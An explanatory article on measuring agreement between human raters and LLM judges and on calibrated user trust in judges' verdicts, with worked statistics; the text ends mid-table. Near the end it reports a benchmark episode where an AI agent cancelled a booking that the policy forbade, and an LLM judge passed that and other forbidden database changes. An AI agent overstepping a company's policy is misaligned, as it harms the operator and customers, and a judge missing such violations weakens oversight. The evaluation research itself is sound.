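# Agreement between human raters and LLM judges, and how to show judges' explanations so that users trust them appropriately

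## What an LLM judge does, and what agreement and calibrated trust mean

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of AI systems against criteria written by a person. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because open questions usually have many good answers, so developers learn little from comparing a chatbot's reply word by word with a reference answer. The practice has spread quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 7 medical studies from 2024 that used an LLM judge, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

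An LLM judge stands in for human raters, so it matters whether its verdicts match theirs and whether the people who read the verdicts believe the right ones. A judge can match human raters well on average and still have readers who believe the verdicts it got wrong.

An example helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The team pulls 100 replies from the logs. An LLM judge marks each one pass or fail, and so does Ruth, who has worked on the support desk for years and knows the refund policy by heart.

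### What goes in and what comes out

The judge needs a criterion and an item. The criterion might be "the reply answers the question and states the refund policy correctly", and the item is one customer's question with the chatbot's reply. The team can also supply a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. Without the shop's policy in the prompt, for example, a judge can assess whether the refund policy in a reply is plausible, but not whether it is correct. Some developers have the system look up documents for the judge, but Li and colleagues found this in only 6 of their 134 studies.

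An LLM judge produces a verdict, which is a label, a score or a preference, often with an explanation and sometimes with a signal of confidence. These outputs can come from separate steps. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that several hundred people at IBM have used to build judges. The user writes a criterion and lists the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". The model first writes a free-form assessment of the item. It is then prompted to choose one of the permitted answers in light of that assessment, and another prompt has it condense the assessment into the short explanation that the user sees. The user therefore reads a summary of what the model wrote before choosing, which may not be what determined the choice.

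The tool also runs each evaluation a second time with the permitted answers in a different order. If the verdict changes, a red warning for position bias appears beside it, and the developers treat this as a measure of the judge's uncertainty. Users can also enter the verdict they expected. In one example screen, a user entered four summaries of a news story about a dress from *Gone with the Wind* that sold at auction, and the judge failed all four. The user had expected the second to pass, so the tool marks a disagreement beside the judge's explanation, and the user has to decide whether the judge was right to fail the summary for merely copying the article's first two paragraphs.

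An LLM judge can grade without giving an explanation, and the designer chooses whether to ask for one. One prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) forbids any explanation and allows only three outputs: the first answer is better, the second is better, or a tie. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses no written output at all. She takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the digits 1 to 5 as its next word and averages them into a score.

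In direct assessment, the judge grades one output on its own, for example by marking a reply pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same instruction and selects the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the two methods in similar terms. Ruth's 100 replies call for direct assessment. Pairwise comparison would suit the shop's team if they had five versions of the chatbot and wanted to keep one. Ashktorab and colleagues' tool compares every output with every other, which takes ten comparisons for five outputs, and ranks them by how often each one wins. The ranking doesn't show whether an output is correct, because a wrong answer about refunds can still beat a worse one. In studies with the tool's users, people preferred direct assessment when they wanted more control and pairwise comparison for subjective tasks. They also found the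 explanations more useful in direct assessment.

### Measuring agreement

Here is how the grades came out.

| | Ruth passes | Ruth fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| **Judge fails** | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| **Total** | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Ruth and the judge both passed 43 replies and both failed 42, so they agree on 85 of 100, an agreement rate of 0.85.

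Some of that is luck. A judge that tossed a coin for every reply would still agree with Ruth about half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the two raters' label frequencies would produce by themselves:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the agreement rate to expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated. The judge passes 0.50 of the replies and Ruth passes 0.51. Two unrelated raters with those pass rates would both pass 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.255 of the replies and both fail 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.245 of them, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means that agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. Negative values are also possible. The example uses balanced pass rates because kappa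 is much harder to interpret when nearly every reply passes.

Figures like Ruth's also occur in practice. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people label whether a model's response broke a given rule. Two of the six labelled each of the 90 responses, which gave 180 comparisons between the judge and a human. The judge agreed with the human in 86.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies a chance level of about 54%. The human pairs' kappa was within 0.05 of the judge's. Results vary more widely in healthcare, where Li and colleagues report agreement rates with experts from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, and kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10.

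Two other statistics are common. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of raters, to missing data and to ordered scales, where 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scored every reply one point above Ruth would correlate perfectly with her even though their scores never matched.

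### Agreement with whom

Each of these figures can depend heavily on who the second rater is. The most extreme case comes from Narayanan, who used a public set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people doing small paid tasks online) had rated every summary on the same four qualities. Across those qualities, one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

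Carelessness probably doesn't explain the crowdworkers' low agreement with the judge, because one crowdworker's ratings correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they were responding to something in common. The experts' ratings also predicted the crowd's about as badly as the judge's did. The crowd's scores depended mostly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it. It is unclear why the two panels diverged, but they worked under different procedures, and the experts saw each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two other judges also agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance, though not on fluency.

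LLM judges don't always agree closely with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to questions in their own fields. An LLM judge compared the same pairs of answers and agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Some agreement on a two-way choice is expected by chance. If chance agreement was about one half, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 and 0.28. The study used judge models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

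The team wants the judge to apply the standards of one person, Ruth, rather than those of a crowd or a panel of experts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this situation with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers argue that a judge can match a group's consensus without matching any individual in the group. They gave the model between one and eight of an annotator's past judgements, in some conditions with a transcript of the annotator's reasoning. Its accuracy in predicting that annotator's new judgements rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge that knew nothing about the person. A published figure for agreement with crowdworkers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with Ruth. The replies she graded are much better evidence, though there are only 100 of them.

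### Accepting the right verdicts

The judge was meant to spare Ruth the grading. Suppose the team now gives the judge's verdicts to Tom, who manages the chatbot and has to decide which replies need fixing. He sees each verdict with its explanation and can accept or overrule it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with an AI system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. For a judge, this gives four outcomes, since the user can agree or disagree with a verdict that is either right or wrong.

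| | Tom accepts the verdict | Tom rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Verdict is wrong** | Over-reliance, if he would have rejected it unaided | Appropriate reliance |

A verdict is right here if it matches the grade that Ruth would give. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a right verdict. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict that one would not have reached unaided. If Tom would have passed a bad reply anyway, and the judge passes it too, his mistake isn't over-reliance, because the judge didn't cause it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that many use a looser definition, under which accepting any wrong advice counts as over-reliance. The stricter definition requires knowing what the person thought before seeing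 the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected such a first answer.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is an attitude, while over-reliance is a behavior. People can over-rely on a system they don't trust because it saves them time or reduces their workload. Tom may think poorly of the judge and still accept everything it produces on a busy Friday.

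Even where trust and behaviour go together, their average levels don't show where in the table a person falls. In the example of 100 replies, Ruth considers 85 of the judge's verdicts right and 15 wrong. Suppose Tom and a colleague both rate their trust in the judge at 6 out of 7, and each accepts 85 verdicts. Tom accepts the 85 right ones and overrules the 15 wrong ones, so every reply gets the correct grade. His colleague accepts all 15 wrong verdicts and overrules 15 of the right ones, so only 70 replies get the correct grade, fewer than the 85 that blind acceptance would have given. Yet their trust ratings and their counts of accepted verdicts are the same. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of the "agreement fraction", the share of decisions in which users side with the AI, which 8 of their 22 experiments report.

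The team should want calibrated trust from Tom. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) take this to mean trust that matches what a system can do in the cases at hand, and they point out that higher trust is not desirable in itself. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The same paper notes that, in practice, researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by observing how often people follow the system.

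Experience with an AI system does not seem to be enough to calibrate people's trust in it. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK assess an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions, and their trust did not become steadily better calibrated. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people hard reasoning questions and let them discuss some of these with an AI assistant. The assistant had a record of always arguing for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the unreliable assistant no less often than the reliable one. The assistant was instructed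 to persuade people in a back-and-forth conversation, which is a stronger influence than a paragraph next to a grade. Still, Tom's position resembles that of the participants without feedback, because nobody tells him afterwards which verdicts were right.

People who build and study LLM judges draw different conclusions from all this. Some think a judge is ready to use once it matches human raters about as well as they match each other. Others answer that agreement is not enough, since a judge can agree with people for bad reasons or fail on the cases that matter most. A more practical group would show users the judge's reasons and its record of agreement beside each verdict. Some researchers would instead have Tom grade each reply before he sees the verdict, so that it cannot influence his opinion. Much of the dispute is about four questions: what an agreement figure means, what to compare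 a judge with when people disagree among themselves, whether an explanation gives the judge's real reasons, and whether reading explanations helps people catch its mistakes.

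## The case for trusting a judge that matches human agreement

The idea that a judge is good enough once it matches human raters goes back to 2023. The usual tests of language models could hardly distinguish a chatbot that people enjoyed using from the base model it was built on. Human votes could, but they were slow and expensive to collect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4 vote as well, and compared its votes with people's.

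The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight areas, such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. Six models answered all of them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and either picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 did the same. Because GPT-4 often favoured whichever answer came first, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted.

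The study defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. The raters are two different people when measuring human–human agreement, and GPT-4 and one person when measuring judge–human agreement.

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 and a person, first question** | 66% | 85% |
| **Two people, first question** | 63% | 81% |
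| **GPT-4 and a person, follow-up** | 66% | 85% |
| **Two people, follow-up** | 67% | 82% |
| **Two raters voting at random** | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did, whether or not ties are counted. The paper's headline figure of over 80% comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out roughly a third of the comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people a little less often when it scored each answer separately and the researchers converted the scores into preferences. Counting ties, it agreed with them 60% of the time on the first question and 59% on the follow-up using this method.

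Zheng and colleagues also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the one they prefer. GPT-4 agreed with these visitors 64% of the time when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded. There is no comparable figure for agreement between humans, because each visitor votes on their own conversation.

A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on the first question, just by picking the popular answer. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. The ceiling for a judge is therefore how often a person agrees with the majority. On the first question, without ties, that was 90%, partly because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. GPT-4's 85% is about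 halfway between that ceiling and the 81% agreement between two people.

Some of the remaining disagreements may have been human mistakes. When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's verdict and explanation. People called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. It's hard to tell how often they had noticed an error and how often the explanation had merely persuaded them.

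### One more rater

These results led to a good argument for trusting such judges. Much of what judges grade has no answer key. Whether one travel post is more engaging than another is a matter of opinion, and people's opinions differ. Organisations accept this and routinely use a single human rater's grades. The shop would have let one of Ruth's colleagues grade the chatbot's replies while she was on holiday. If the judge differs from Ruth no more than that colleague does, the shop needs a further reason to accept the colleague's grades but reject the judge's.

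On this view, it would also be a mistake to require a fixed, high level of agreement, such as 95%. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out that individual people disagree with the majority too, so a human rater wouldn't get a perfect score either. How high a person could score depends on the task. An accuracy of 70% might be excellent for grading jokes but terrible for checking refund policies, and the only way to tell is to measure how often the human raters agree with each other.

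Cost is another reason to use a judge. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions. At a dollar a question, the shop can afford to have people grade 100 replies but probably not every reply in its logs. A judge can grade them all. Even if its grades are slightly worse than a person's, the team may learn more from 100,000 of them than from 100 human grades.

The claim is only that, for items like those tested, replacing one human rater with the judge would leave the grades about as good on average. It doesn't follow that any particular verdict is right, that the judge will do equally well on a different kind of item, or that its explanations are true. And if the human raters were careless, a judge that matches them is only as good as another careless rater.

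Even for similar items, a judge's agreement with people can vary widely around its average. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. A team choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement near 70%.

"About as often as people agree with each other" is also too vague to act on. A team needs to know how close the judge must come to the human agreement rate, and how many items it takes to be sure. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several procedures that give a definite answer.

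### Leaving out one person at a time

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) address a team's choice between using the judge and recruiting another person. They leave out one human rater at a time and check whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining raters. The closer of the two represents the group better.

For each item i and each left-out person j, the procedure computes two scores. S(judge) is the share of the remaining raters whose label the judge matches, and S(person) is the same share for the person left out. (For numerical ratings, Calderon and colleagues use the distance from the remaining ratings instead.) The scores give two indicators:

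W_judge = 1 if S(judge) ≥ S(person), otherwise 0

W_person = 1 if S(person) ≥ S(judge), otherwise 0

A tie counts for both sides. Averaging each indicator over all the items gives ρ_judge, the estimated probability that the judge does at least as well as person j, and ρ_person, the probability of the reverse. The judge wins against person j if the data show that

ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

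To rule out luck, they use a one-sided t-test. Let d be W_person − W_judge for each item, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n items. Then

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t means that the judge's shortfall is reliably smaller than the allowance. Each person has a separate test, and running more tests makes a win by chance more likely. The tests also depend on each other, because each person helps to form the standard for the rest. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% even when tests are dependent. The winning rate is the share of people whom the judge beats after this correction, and the judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

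Suppose two of Ruth's colleagues on the support desk, Dev and Ines, grade the same 100 replies.

| How the four grades split | Replies |
|---|---|
| All four agree | 68 |
| Judge alone against all three people | 10 |
| Ruth alone against the other three | 1 |
| Dev alone against the other three | 8 |
| Ines alone against the other three | 6 |
| Judge and Dev against Ruth and Ines | 2 |
| Judge and Ines against Ruth and Dev | 2 |
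| Judge and Ruth against Dev and Ines | 3 |

The test leaves out Ruth first. The judge does worse than Ruth only on the 10 replies where both her colleagues agree with her and not with the judge, so ρ_judge is 0.90. She does worse than the judge only on the one reply where both colleagues agree with the judge and not with her, so ρ_person is 0.99. They tie on every other reply. The judge's average shortfall is therefore 0.09. The allowance is 0.15 because the three are skilled raters, and t is −1.87. If the judge's true shortfall were as large as the allowance, the probability of a result at least this favourable (the p-value) would be 0.032.

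Repeating the same steps for Dev and Ines completes the table. With three tests, the correction multiplies 0.05 by 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 for the smallest, middle and largest p-value, and divides each result by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

| Left out | ρ_judge | ρ_person | t | p-value | Threshold | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dev** | 0.90 | 0.92 | −3.05 | 0.0015 | 0.009 | Yes |
| **Ines** | 0.90 | 0.94 | −2.75 | 0.0036 | 0.018 | Yes |
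| **Ruth** | 0.90 | 0.99 | −1.87 | 0.032 | 0.027 | No |

The judge beats two of the three people, a winning rate of 0.67, and passes. Without the correction, it would have beaten Ruth too.

The team might be uneasy about this result, since it wanted Ruth's standards in particular. Calderon and colleagues have a variant for this case, in which one trusted expert's labels count as correct and the judge competes with less expert people to match them. The judge matches Ruth on 85 replies, while Dev matches her on 86 and Ines on 88. With the same allowance, the judge counts as beating both colleagues. So it can stand in for Ruth about as well as they can, though it is not as good as Ruth herself.

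The result depends heavily on the allowance. With 0.1 instead of 0.15, the judge in the main example wouldn't beat anyone. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data, where nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3 and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Their recommended values are also debatable. They recommend the largest allowance when the judge replaces experts, because experts cost the most. That makes sense for a budget, but people often hire experts because mistakes would be serious. Calderon and colleagues list the seriousness of mistakes as one reason to choose a different value, and a team that does so would be wise to set the value before seeing the results.

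The test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two of the models couldn't process images. With plain instructions and no examples in the prompt, the models passed as follows.

| What people rated or wrote | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
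| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
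| Quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

In total, the models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. A model can also pass on a whole dataset while failing on part of it. On skin lesions, all the models passed for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, every model passed for sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on news summaries, but nothing helped on MT-Bench.

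The failure on MT-Bench, where this argument began, is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. A judge that did as well as people can still fail the test if there is too little data to show it. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items, with about two experts for each, so leaving one out usually leaves a single person to compare with. With so little data, even a good judge would often fail. Still, anyone who wants to cite MT-Bench as proof that a judge can replace a person should know that these models didn't meet the stricter standard there.

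Many datasets don't suit the test because it needs the same few people to label the same items, and crowdworkers often label a handful of items and leave. Omar and colleagues, who include all three of the original test's inventors, dropped this requirement. Their procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks a few human labels for each (say, three), and computes Krippendorff's alpha for this human panel. It then replaces one label per item with the judge's and computes alpha again. The judge passes if the swap reliably adds no more than 10% to the panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha). If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's has to stay above 0.56.

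In simulations where the researchers knew whether the judge was better or worse than the people, this version was correct more often than the original. They then applied it to 18 models on 20 datasets, including 11 that the original test couldn't handle. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Judges that could replace a human rater are therefore common, but a team that assumed it had one would be wrong at least half the time.

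### Comparing the judge with the spread among people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, which is whether the judge's kappa falls within the natural spread of kappas between pairs of people.

They had three trained raters score 1,994 answers to factual questions as right, partly right or wrong, with the correct answer in front of them. Fifty-four models did the same. A model first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the raters' average scores, and 36 did. For the second step, the researchers averaged each model's kappa with the three people and computed a z-score:

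z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the human–human kappas and σ is their standard deviation. Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if its z is between −1 and 1. They call a judge with z above 1 "super-consistent", because it agrees with people noticeably more than people agree with each other. Half of the 54 models qualified, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. Larger and newer models didn't always do better. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, was super-consistent, while GPT-4o and GPT-5's chat model scored below the human-like range.

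It is unclear whether being super-consistent is good. Such a judge may be filtering out individual people's slips, or it may be following the majority on answers that people could reasonably grade either way. Han and colleagues say they can't tell which from their benchmark. In the example of the votes A, A and B, picking A raises agreement whether the B was a slip or a reasonable grade.

Han and colleagues report an average human–human kappa of 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 gets a z-score of almost exactly zero. The z-scores use a human average that varies with the judge in the group, and it seems to be nearer 0.78. Only five of the 54 judges reach 0.801. More seriously, σ is calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three raters. If those kappas happened to be nearly equal, hardly any judge would count as human-like.

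The support desk example shows how much the choice of procedure can matter. If everyone passes about half the replies, the kappas between Ruth, Dev and Ines are 0.72, 0.76 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The judge's kappas with the three of them average 0.61, which gives a z-score of −2. The judge could therefore replace a human rater under Calderon and colleagues' rule but is well outside the human range under Han and colleagues' rule. The results differ largely because only the first rule makes an allowance for the judge's lower cost.

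### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Both approaches end with a single decision about the judge as a whole. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, decide item by item instead. The judge gives each verdict a confidence between 0 and 1. The team keeps verdicts above some threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. With the right threshold, the verdicts it keeps will agree with people at a rate chosen in advance. Formally, the procedure finds a threshold λ such that

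P(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, for example, there is at least a 90% chance of ending up with a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

To find λ, the team needs a calibration set, a sample of items that people have already labelled. The team starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and measures how often the verdicts above it disagree with the human labels. Because the sample is small, the observed disagreement rate could be below the true rate by chance, so the team uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true rate. It lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the test until the bound exceeds α, then sets λ to the last threshold that passed.

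The bound matters in small samples. Suppose 60 of Ruth's replies are above some threshold and the judge disagrees with her on 3 of them. The disagreement rate is 5%, but its upper bound is about 11%, so the team can't promise 90% agreement. With 2 disagreements, the upper bound falls to about 9%, so the team can promise it.

The promise holds even if the confidence scores are poor, so long as disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. With poor scores, though, the judge keeps few verdicts. The two obvious scores, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer and the confidence it states when asked, both greatly overestimated how often people would agree. This happened even with GPT-4-turbo, which other researchers had found to match the majority about as well as an average person does. Jung and colleagues got better scores by prompting the model five times, each time with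 sample judgements from a different human rater, and averaging the results.

One test of the method used pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human raters. The system tried a small model first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, and returned no verdict if none was confident enough. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target 90.8% of the time, almost exactly the guaranteed rate. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every pair. But the system returned a verdict on only 56% of the pairs. On a set of real chatbot conversations, with an easier target of 80%, it returned a verdict on 79%, and the two cheaper models judged most of those.

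This is in some ways the most useful version of the view, because the team can choose how much agreement it needs and send Ruth the replies the judge doesn't decide. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that new replies come from the same source as the calibration set, so if the shop rewrites its refund policy or updates its chatbot, the promised agreement rate is no longer guaranteed until Ruth labels a new sample. The second is that the majority vote can serve as the human label when there are several raters, which hides how divided they were. The promised rate is also an average over all the replies the judge decides, so the judge could still do badly on some rare kind of reply, such as complaints about damaged goods.

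### Recent validations

Most teams use none of these procedures. They have people label a sample, report how often the judge agrees with those labels, and use the judge if the rate looks high enough.

Agreement rates often look respectable. In the 13 medical studies from which Li and colleagues collected them, the median was 0.83. That is close to GPT-4's rate on MT-Bench with ties excluded, and mistakes matter much more in medicine. But those 13 studies are a small part of the review, and researchers whose judge agreed poorly with doctors may have been less keen to publish. A rate of 0.83 also means little unless we know how often doctors agree with each other on the same items.

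*EUDAIMONIA*, the test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, also reports how well human raters agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.76, compared with 0.71 between the raters and the judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The raters labelled so few responses that the difference could easily be due to chance. They also belonged to the researchers' own group and probably shared an understanding of the rules that outsiders would lack.

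The judge also came from a company whose models it was grading, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with judges from OpenAI and Google. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This check provides evidence that agreement with people can't, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare models, and a judge can make a fair number of mistakes on single responses without changing the models' order.

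The study illustrates why people find this view attractive. Grading 26 models on 3,147 checks each takes about 82,000 verdicts, but the human raters covered only 90 responses.

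## The case that agreement is not enough

Ruth and the judge agreed on 85 of the shop's 100 replies. Suppose the judge had ignored the refund policy and passed any reply that was polite and well organised. It could still have matched Ruth 85 times if the chatbot's policy mistakes were mostly in muddled replies. If the shop then installed a new chatbot that wrote clearly but still got refunds wrong, the judge would pass almost all of its replies, and the team could not have predicted this from the old agreement rate.

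Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its results depend on the quality it is meant to measure, rather than on something that often accompanies that quality. An LLM judge can agree with human raters on a sample in either case, so critics who think agreement is not enough want separate evidence of construct validity.

### Editing what the judge grades

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, look for that evidence by editing an item and checking whether the verdict changes. At the shop, putting a reply in a more formal tone shouldn't affect whether it states the refund policy correctly. Changing "within 30 days" to "within 60 days" should. This gives two measures:

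S = P(same verdict | the edit leaves the quality unchanged)

R = P(different verdict | the edit changes the quality)

A good judge scores near 1 on both S and R. Neither number is enough by itself, because a judge that passes everything has a perfect S but an R of 0, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has a perfect R but an S of 0. Averaging the two doesn't help, since both of these judges would get 0.5. Most earlier research on judges' biases measured only S. For example, showing a judge the same two answers in a different order tests whether the verdict stays the same when it should.

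The criterion in the experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example by extending it to a larger population. Others made it more forceful, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the style. One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. To avoid testing models against the judgments of other models, the researchers had three people decide whether each edit made the claim go too far, without telling them which version was the original. The people confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change the verdict. They couldn't agree on whether two kinds of control edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, were harmless, so the researchers dropped both kinds.

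Chen and colleagues tested seven judges across four domains. They asked each judge for a graded score and chose the cut-off so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengthening a quantifier** | Yes | 44.5% |
| **Extending the claim to another field** | Yes | 44.5% |
| **Deleting the conditions of the finding** | Yes | 37.9% |
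| **Turning one observation into a general rule** | Yes | 35.8% |
| **Widening the population** | Yes | 29.9% |
| **Adding an intensifier** | Yes | 23.5% |
| **Removing a hedge** | Yes | 21.0% |
| **Reordering clauses** | No | 8.4% |
| **Changing the tone** | No | 5.3% |
| **Changing the formatting** | No | 2.9% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an R of 0.56, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, only 0.09. These are mostly small, cheap models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. The scale may also hide some changes, since a judge can lower its score slightly without crossing the cut-off. The abstract also reports what happens when a prompt demands accuracy, but the paper later says that experiment hasn't been run. Even so, a judge that keeps its verdict four times out of five when someone deletes a hedge is probably not grading how well the claim fits its evidence.

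Chen and colleagues suspect that an ordinary comparison with human labels would not have revealed this. They trained simple models to predict which of two answers people had preferred, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, the set of conversations on which Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, these models matched 67.4% of the human votes, where chance is 50%. GPT-4 agreed with people there 85% of the time, excluding ties. So a program that can't tell whether an answer is true achieved roughly half of GPT-4's lead over chance. GPT-4 may not have relied on those features at all, and people may honestly prefer longer answers, but agreement with these votes can't settle either question.

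Another warning sign is a judge that gives nearly the same score on every criterion. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined several popular judges on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria they were supposed to grade separately. Such a judge may be repeating one overall rating for each criterion.

### A polite conversation and a forbidden cancellation

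A judge can miss more when it grades agents that act on a customer's behalf. In the benchmark tau2-bench, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database, subject to a written policy. The benchmark includes the correct final state of the database, so it can score each conversation, or episode, without a judge. A real company usually has no such answer key, so in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes and also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini grade the transcripts.

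In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed it.

The judge graded every episode twice and repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the benchmark failed. The benchmark failed 1,007 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of them. Because the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, its agreement with the benchmark was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.07). The high pass rate also makes its consistency less impressive, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would match about 92% of the time.

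Since the benchmark could have been wrong, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing any of the automatic scores. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed all 11. Im then tried longer transcripts, stronger models and adding the policy to the prompt, and compared the judges with a simple rule that fails an episode if the database changed when the task called for no change, or stayed the same when the task called for a change.

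| Evaluator, with full transcripts | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
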